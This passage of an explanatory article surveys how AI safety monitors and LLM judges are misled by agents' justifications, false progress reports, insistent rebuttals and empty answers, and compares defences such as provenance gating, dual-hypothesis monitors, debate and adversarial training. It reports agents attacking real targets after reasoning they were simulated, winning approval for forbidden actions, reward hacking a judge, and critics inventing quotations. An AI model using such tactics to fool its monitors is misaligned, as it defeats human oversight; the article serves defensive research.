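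In another incident, by contrast, an unreleased research model eventually noticed that it was attacking a real target and described the harm in its reasoning. The monitor caught the incident, but Anthropic thinks it probably wouldn't have without that description, because the actions and their results showed little sign of the harm. These two records match the two halves of the formula almost too neatly, and there are only two of them. The percentages also count actions within a single run, where a monitor that accepts the claim of a simulation once will tend to accept it for every later step.

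Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the situation was simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the preceding story, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic's earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, listed motivated reasoning among the causes of the incidents. But Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight, so its reasoning probably wasn't aimed at the monitor it misled.

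Agents can also deliberately address a justification to the monitor. In *Persuade Me If You Can*, the most capable agent won approval for forbidden actions 7% of the time when it couldn't justify them, 43% when it could, and 54% when the monitor could also read its reasoning.

### False accounts of progress

An agent's account can also misstate what happened. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine AI judges on 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites, such as booking a room. Each record contained screenshots, the agent's actions and its reasoning. The judge decided whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning, so any change in the verdicts had to result from the rewriting.

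False claims of progress misled the judges most. For GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, they raised the share of failed tasks judged successful by 20 to 30 percentage points. Making the reasoning sound more confident, without adding any claims, raised that share by 5 to 10 points. Making the reasoning sound more careful had less effect.

In one example, an agent had to make a booking starting on 30 March but selected 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the mistake when it read the agent's original reasoning. But it passed the task when it read a rewritten version in which the agent claimed that the site had confirmed the right date, even though the record still contained enough evidence to reject that claim.

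The rewritten records also misled the more resistant judges. OpenAI's o4-mini approved about 14% of failed tasks, up from about 6% with the unaltered records, an increase of 7.5 percentage points, or 117% in relative terms. Judges with similar accuracy on the unaltered records differed widely in how easily the rewritten ones misled them, so an operator can't use ordinary accuracy to predict which judge will be hard to mislead.

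The researchers wrote these false accounts for the experiment, so the results don't show how often agents produce them unprompted. In a smaller test that was closer to normal use, two agents built on the same model worked on 50 web tasks, one told to report problems plainly and the other told to play them down. They succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the second agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points.

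### Answering back

A monitor may have to judge an agent again after blocking one of its actions. When the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else. In limited reruns of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 often responded to a block with a similar action, and the tool blocked that too.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether a model gives way more easily to an objection that arrives after it has answered. Eight models worked through multiple-choice questions step by step. For each model, the researchers selected questions on which another model had reached a different answer. They then presented the other model's reasoning in one of two ways, either as a follow-up from the user or side by side with the first answer for the model to judge. These are the percentages of correct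 answers that each model gave up:

| Model | Follow-up rebuttal | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7 | 35.5 |

Seven of the eight accepted the same argument more often as a follow-up rebuttal than in a side-by-side comparison. On average, they abandoned 45% of their correct answers after a rebuttal and 31% in the comparison. They also corrected more of their wrong answers after a rebuttal, 66% compared with 56%. Subtracting the rate of harmful changes from the rate of helpful ones gives a smaller net gain for the rebuttal, 21.1 percentage points compared with 24.6.

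Models gave up more of their correct answers when the rebuttal included more of the reasoning: 16% when it contained only a different answer, 34% with half of the reasoning, and 45% with all of it. They also gave in more often when the rebuttal was better argued than their own answer. But a short, casual assertion with no reasons made them give up 76%. A safety monitor that responds this way would be more vulnerable to an agent that insists than to one that argues its case.

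*Challenging the Evaluator* used questions with known answers and tested no reasoning models. *Stability vs. Manipulability* tested two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which each chose the better of two answers to 100 prompts. They changed only two of their 200 verdicts when they saw the same case again, and none when the researchers neutrally asked them to reconsider. But they changed 49% when the researchers argued for the rejected answer, and 74% when the objection cited outside experts, a weakness that rerunning identical cases would not have revealed. The objections reversed 45% of the verdicts that matched human preferences and 54% of those that didn't, so they were almost as effective against right verdicts as wrong ones.

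It is less clear that the judges were following the objection. In a second test, the researchers chose at random which answer to argue for, so that about half the time they were supporting the verdict the judge had already given. This time 19.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers measured whether the changes went in the direction of the argument:

steering = P(verdict favours the named answer after the argument) − P(same after a neutral request)

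The result was −0.018, practically zero, so the judges must have dropped verdicts that the argument supported about as often as verdicts that it opposed. These figures imply that an opposing argument changed only about 18% of verdicts in the second test, which is hard to reconcile with 49% in the first. The judges seem to have changed their verdicts more because of pressure than because the argument convinced them. But if a monitor has correctly blocked an action, the reason for a change makes little difference, because any change of verdict lets the action through.

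### Monitors that flag too much

Reading a model's reasoning can also push a monitor towards false alarms. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then read the output and flagged signs of misbehaviour, such as relying on the hint. When the monitored model was Qwen3-14B, the monitor missed misbehaviour in 2.28% of all cases and raised false alarms in 54.7%.

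Those figures need some unpacking. Yang and colleagues define them as products of overall rates:

misses = (1 − share flagged) × share of answers that switched to the hinted option

false alarms = share flagged × share of answers that stayed the same

The averages imply that the monitor flagged nearly 90% of Qwen3-14B's outputs, while about 62% of the model's answers stayed the same. False alarms would therefore also make up close to 90% of the harmless cases. But multiplying overall rates doesn't show whether the monitor flagged the right cases more often than the wrong ones, because a monitor that flagged 90% of outputs at random would get the same two scores.

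The false alarms probably occur because a careful model writes down bad ideas in order to reject them. If a trace considers the hint and dismisses it, a monitor that reacts to the mention will flag a model that did nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that monitors focus on such details and overlook whether the model reached the right conclusion. Monitors also made the opposite error. In one example, a model openly wrote that it was relying on an answer in the question's metadata, and the monitor accepted this as a reasonable use of the information.

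These results cast some doubt on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's success against motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll counted only violations that a monitor approved, and a monitor that flags almost everything will approve very few. Gemini may have been more discriminating in their study, which used different prompts and cases. But an operator would need to know how often it flags compliant answers before treating it as hard to fool.

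### Whether capability matters more than reasoning

The contrast between Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite suggests that capability protects a monitor, but Gemini also reasoned before its verdict. *Gaming the Judge* better separates capability from reasoning. False accounts of progress misled GLM-4.1V, a small model that reasons before it answers, and GPT-4o, a larger one that doesn't, to a similar degree. Reasoning was therefore not enough to protect GLM-4.1V. Using more computing for each verdict reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

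General capability doesn't reliably predict how easily a judge is swayed either. In Kim and Khashabi's results, GPT-4.1 nano was much easier to sway than the larger GPT-4.1 models, but Llama 3.3 70B gave up more correct answers under rebuttal than any other model. *Gaming the Judge* attributes the resistance of o4-mini and GPT-5 mini to the more specific skill of basing the verdict on what the screenshots show. Both models also reason, which may have helped them use that skill.

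Opus 4.8 is far more capable than any of these judges, and it still accepted the claim that the internet was simulated. Its task was harder, though. Gemini was reading a small model's excuses and could check them against a short list of rules. Opus 4.8 was reading the excuses of a model from Anthropic's most powerful class, and had to weigh clues scattered across a long record to decide whether the internet was real. Mythos 5 itself could interpret those clues correctly when it saw them one at a time, but misread them when it was following its own story. A more capable monitor may fail in the same way if it starts from the agent's story.

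## Safeguards against persuasion

Telling an AI judge to beware of persuasion, or to reflect on its own biases, has had mixed results in experiments. Other safeguards change what the monitor reads, what it has to write before its verdict, or what it learns in training. An operator can use some of these without knowing what arguments the monitor will face, which is a large advantage because someone whose argument fails can write a new one.

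### Withholding the interested party's text

An argument can't persuade a monitor that never reads it. Wang and colleagues built the Provenance Gate, a defence for typed decision models, on this principle. The software that runs the model sorts incoming text by source. The record describes the case, authorised entries come from people or systems with the authority to change the facts, and unauthorised entries come from everyone else. The model can then make up to three decisions:

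d₁ = decision on the record alone

d₂ = decision on the record and the authorised entries

d₃ = decision on everything, including the unauthorised entries

The gate returns d₂. If d₃ differs from d₂, the outsiders' comments must have caused the difference, so the gate reports an attempted manipulation. The gate needs one extra query only when there are authorised entries, because without them d₂ is the same as d₁, which the software already has.

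A gate that rechecked a decision only when it changed would run fewer checks, but an outsider could exploit that. Suppose the monitor has approved the deletion of old customer records because a second copy exists. The backup system, an authorised source, then reports that the second copy is lost, and at the same moment an outsider posts an argument for deleting the records anyway. If the argument cancels the effect of the report, the decision stays at "approve", so the gate would let the deletion through without rechecking it.

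A source authorised only to report facts might also change the rule, for example by writing that old records don't count as customer data. The query for d₂ therefore includes a second question, about whether any entry changes or reinterprets the rule. If the authorised entries have changed the decision and the model puts the probability of "no" below 50%, the gate sends the case to a person.

Outsiders can't influence the gate's answer, because the gate works it out from d₁, d₂ and the reply to the question about the rule, and the model produces all three without seeing the outsiders' comments. The comments can change only d₃, and so whether the gate reports an attempt.

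This proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A reasoning monitor often doesn't, so the gate would sometimes report manipulation when the answer had only changed by chance, though the outsider's wording would still have no effect on the answer. The more important assumption is that the software labels every source correctly. Anyone who can insert text into the record, or take over an authorised account, gets past the gate. The proof also doesn't show that the answer is right, because the model can still misjudge the trusted material.

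Wang and colleagues replayed 75 attacks that had changed Jev's decisions, this time with various defences in place. They then let the attacker adapt to most of the defences and measured how far the number of successes fell:

| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked, of 75 | Fall in successes against an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that comments are unverified opinions | 41 | 30% |
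| Marking where the comments begin and end | 43 | 30% |
| Repeating the task after the comments | 31 | 38% |
| Discarding comments that seem to change the rule | 49 | 62% |
| Provenance Gate | 75 | – |

The gate was not tested against an adapted attack, since the proof already rules out any effect from one. The test questions were about passages, stories and reviews, so the gate has not yet been tested on safety decisions.

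A drawback is that outsiders have no effect even when they are right. If an anonymous commenter points out that the second copy is corrupt, the gate holds back the change until an authorised reviewer takes it up. With a weak model, the gate can also hold back legitimate changes. In a test with 18 records, it accepted every authorised change of fact on Jev but wrongly held back 45.5% of them on kev-0.8B, the smallest model.

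An operator could apply the same principle to an AI agent by treating its justification as unauthorised text. That would have helped Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 incident, but it also hides any reasoning that would reveal a violation. To get both benefits, the operator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning, and act if either run flags the case. The reasoning can then add flags but not remove them. In the earlier invented example, where the monitor already caught 90% of harmful cases, reading the reasoning lowered recall by five points, but under this rule it would raise recall by four points. The rule requires a second run and produces more false alarms, since a harmless action has two chances of being flagged.

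These safeguards don't help when the argument is part of what the monitor has to judge. A chatbot user can put a request and the case for granting it in a single sentence, so the monitor has to read both.

### Making the monitor argue both sides

A monitor that must read an argument for approval can at least write the case against it. Islam and colleagues trained a monitor called ARBITER to do this for messages to chatbots, using a method they call dual-hypothesis reasoning. The monitor writes three short passages:

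- The safe hypothesis gives the strongest plausible harmless reading of the message.
- The unsafe hypothesis gives the strongest plausible harmful reading.
- The deliberation compares them and decides which one the message supports better.

The monitor then names the winning hypothesis, gives its verdict and, if the verdict is "unsafe", lists the words in the message that led to it. Each hypothesis can be up to 24 tokens long, and the deliberation up to 40.

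The model wrote its own training traces without seeing the correct labels, so they weren't defences of a known verdict. Training then minimised a weighted sum of the average errors in each part of the output:

total error = 1.0 × verdict + 1.0 × listed words + 0.5 × winner + 0.2 × alignment + 0.1 × reasoning + 0.1 × formatting

The alignment term mainly encourages the deliberation to resemble, in the model's internal representation, whichever hypothesis matches the correct label.

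Islam and colleagues compared ARBITER with a version that wrote an ordinary one-sided trace but was trained with the same kind of weighting. ARBITER had the higher F1 in seven of nine combinations of training and test data. These included all six in which the test data came from a different collection than the training data, where its lead was 0.1 to 4.2 points, so arguing both sides seems to help most with unfamiliar messages. The training method mattered at least as much, since with ordinary training, a monitor that argued both sides did worse in eight of the nine combinations than one that didn't reason at all.

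The test closest to persuasion used WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. ARBITER caught 96.2% of them and flagged 7.6% of the harmless messages. But the disguises targeted chatbots rather than monitors. There is also no result for the one-sided version, so it is unclear how much the second hypothesis contributed.

It is also unclear how closely the verdict depends on the comparison. Two people reviewed 200 of ARBITER's traces and found that the deliberation didn't support the verdict in about 15% of them.

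When the monitor argues both sides, the persuader's case is no longer the only one. The persuader still has an advantage, because an embedded justification gives the monitor material for the safe hypothesis, while the monitor has to find the objection itself and fit it into 24 tokens. If the flaw is hard to see, the unsafe hypothesis will be weak, and a fair comparison will favour the persuader.

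ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per message, about ten times as long as a version without reasoning. The same group's follow-up, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, replaces the written passages with 32 special tokens, divided among the two hypotheses and the deliberation. The model processes all the tokens in one pass, which makes it 19.4 times faster than ARBITER. It can write out the passages on request, but only after the verdict, so the passages can't influence the verdict.

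### Letting an opponent answer

Another model might find an objection that the monitor misses. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears a single advocate, who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

In the best-known early comparison, by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), judges answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that judges agreed more often with a single advocate when the advocate was a stronger model, which made their verdicts less accurate. Judges who heard a debate did better. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the benefit shrinks when the judge can read the passage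 too. The debaters may have helped partly by quoting evidence that the judge lacked, and a monitor with the full record of a case would gain less from debate.

Debate has helped human judges in later studies as well. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about Covid-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing one advocate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, then compared people with AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. These are some of the results:

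| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. The gain for people may be somewhat inflated, because they started below the 50% expected from guessing and would probably have improved a little anyway. Among people who heard a single advocate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. A single advocate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, about as much as a debate did.

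Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some AI judges and not others. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a second copy of that model acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge by averaging its F1 on correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

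The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% when it also heard the critic. It mostly summarised the disagreement instead, which shows that a judge can write about both sides at length without testing either. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, an operator can measure how well it recognises wrong solutions compared with the judge, and whether the judge checks its claims. The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

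The debaters in these experiments had not practised on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a Google model over thousands of attempts at maths problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. With no opponent, the model learned to persuade the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's evaluations also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

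Kenton and colleagues then trained a critic alongside the solver. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and it stayed near that level as training continued. A solver that trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

They also ran the judge with its reasoning switched off and its visible response limited to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts got worse much faster, with or without a critic. This is valuable evidence on whether reasoning protects a judge, because the underlying model was the same and the persuaders could adapt to each version of it. However, the word limit may explain some of the difference, and the maths problems had answers that a reasoning judge could work out.

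A critic can mislead the judge too. In early trials, critics won almost every exchange by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of the full-strength judge. In a safety monitor, a dishonest critic would get harmless actions blocked.

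Adding more judges is a weaker remedy. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave each copy an initial belief and let them discuss the debate. Outnumbered copies gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Discussion can therefore spread a mistake among judges that share weaknesses.

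### Training on misleading examples

Developers can also train a monitor to reject the kind of text that misleads it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their training runs collapsed. In that run, a judge compared a model's answers with reference solutions and rewarded the correct ones. The model stopped solving the problems and wrote only a few words of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge still marked correct.

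Researchers tested ten empty answers, each just punctuation or a stock opening phrase, on a range of judges. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them on average, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 accepted 6.0%. To train a judge to reject such answers, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples of judging and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the added examples.

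| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| After 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| After those and 20,000 cut-off solutions | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Ordinary training in judging removed most of the wrong verdicts. Adding the cut-off solutions removed most of the rest, with almost no loss of accuracy on VerifyBench, a general test of judges that have a reference answer.

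Reasoning was a much less reliable defence. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B accepted fewer empty answers (50.9% instead of 66.8%), but the original Qwen2.5-7B accepted far more (40.4% instead of 12.6%). On primary-school maths, the smaller judge's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. This is surprising because a judge can check answers most easily in maths. The judge may be solving the problem itself and then crediting the empty answer with its own solution. Consistent with this explanation, when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the answer and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on the same maths problems fell from 87.6% to zero.

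Bad arguments are harder to train against than empty answers, which a judge can safely reject because they are always wrong. A monitor that learned to reject every embedded justification would block legitimate work, since most justifications contain some truth. The training data would need good and bad arguments that look alike, with reliable labels for both. Some resistance carries over to related tricks, as when retraining a model against false majorities also helped it resist false experts, but it should not be expected to carry over to quite different kinds of argument.

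### Sending unsure cases to a second judge

To save time, an operator might put a single-pass classifier in front of a reasoning monitor as a screen. The screen approves cases with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to the reasoning monitor. At the speeds Islam and colleagues measured, with one case in five going to the second stage, the average time per case would be:

0.067 + 0.2 × 0.664 = 0.20 seconds

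That is less than a third of the time needed to reason about every case. The share of harmful cases that get through is:

missed = A + B × m

The screen approves a share A outright and sends a share B to the reasoning monitor, which wrongly approves a share m of what it receives. The reasoning monitor can reduce only its own wrong approvals, B × m.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that without persuasion the screen approves 5 of 100 harmful cases, blocks 65 and sends 30 to the reasoning monitor, which misses a tenth of what it receives. Eight harmful cases get through. If an argument makes the screen unsure about 30 of the cases it would have blocked, those cases also go to the reasoning monitor, and the total rises only to 11. If the argument makes the screen confidently approve those cases instead, the total rises to 38, and it would be 35 even with a perfect reasoning monitor. The design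 therefore fails when persuasion leaves the screen confident, because the wrongly approved cases never reach the reasoning monitor.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on Jev, with a person as the second stage. The person reviewed yes-or-no answers when the probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, and other answers when Jev's confidence was below 0.8. This caught 48 of the 75 successful attacks and missed the other 27, where Jev was confident in a wrong answer. It also sent the person 56 of the 216 correct decisions.

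The test made successful attacks on yes-or-no questions hard to catch. An attack on one of these counted as a success only if it pushed the probability at least 0.1 past the threshold of 0.5, which was outside the range for review. Practically all 20 successes on these questions must therefore have escaped, so the arrangement caught about 48 of the other 55. But a real persuader who knew the range would also aim past it. When the attack adapted to the arrangement, it still succeeded in 13 of 60 cases, compared with 21 without any defence.

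Measuring the screen's confidence before it reads the justification would close part of this gap. Single-pass models mostly changed verdicts they were already unsure of, so low initial confidence is a useful warning. The operator could also run the screen with and without the justification and send every case where the verdicts differ for review, however confident the screen is with the justification included. This works only if the software can separate the justification from the case, as the Provenance Gate does.

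The single-pass model should be the screen, and not only because it is faster. Reasoning tends to push scores towards 0 or 1, so a reasoning monitor in the first stage would send fewer of its own mistakes to the second stage for checking.

### Which safeguards need to know the argument

| Safeguard | Does the operator need to know the argument in advance? | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding text | No | Correct labels for who wrote what |
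| Arguing both sides | No | A monitor that can find the objection itself |
| An opponent | No | An opponent that spots flaws the monitor misses, and a monitor that checks its claims |
| Training on misleading examples | Yes, at least the general kind | Examples that resemble future arguments |
| A second judge for unsure cases | No | Arguments that leave the screen in doubt |

Wang and colleagues' results show that a defence against one kind of argument tends to miss others. One of their filters discarded comments that seemed to reinterpret the rule, and it recognised 46 of 51 such comments from earlier attacks. When the attacker adapted, six of the eight attacks that still succeeded used other kinds of argument. A monitor trained on a fixed set of misleading examples is likely to have the same problem, so its developer would have to keep adding new ones.

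Withholding text is the only one of the five safeguards that works just as well when nobody can find a flaw in the argument. It suits AI agents best, because the software that runs an agent already distinguishes the agent's text from text that came from the systems it used. When a chatbot message contains its own justification, the operator has to rely on the monitor or an opponent to find the flaw. A policy with precise definitions makes the flaw easier for both to find.
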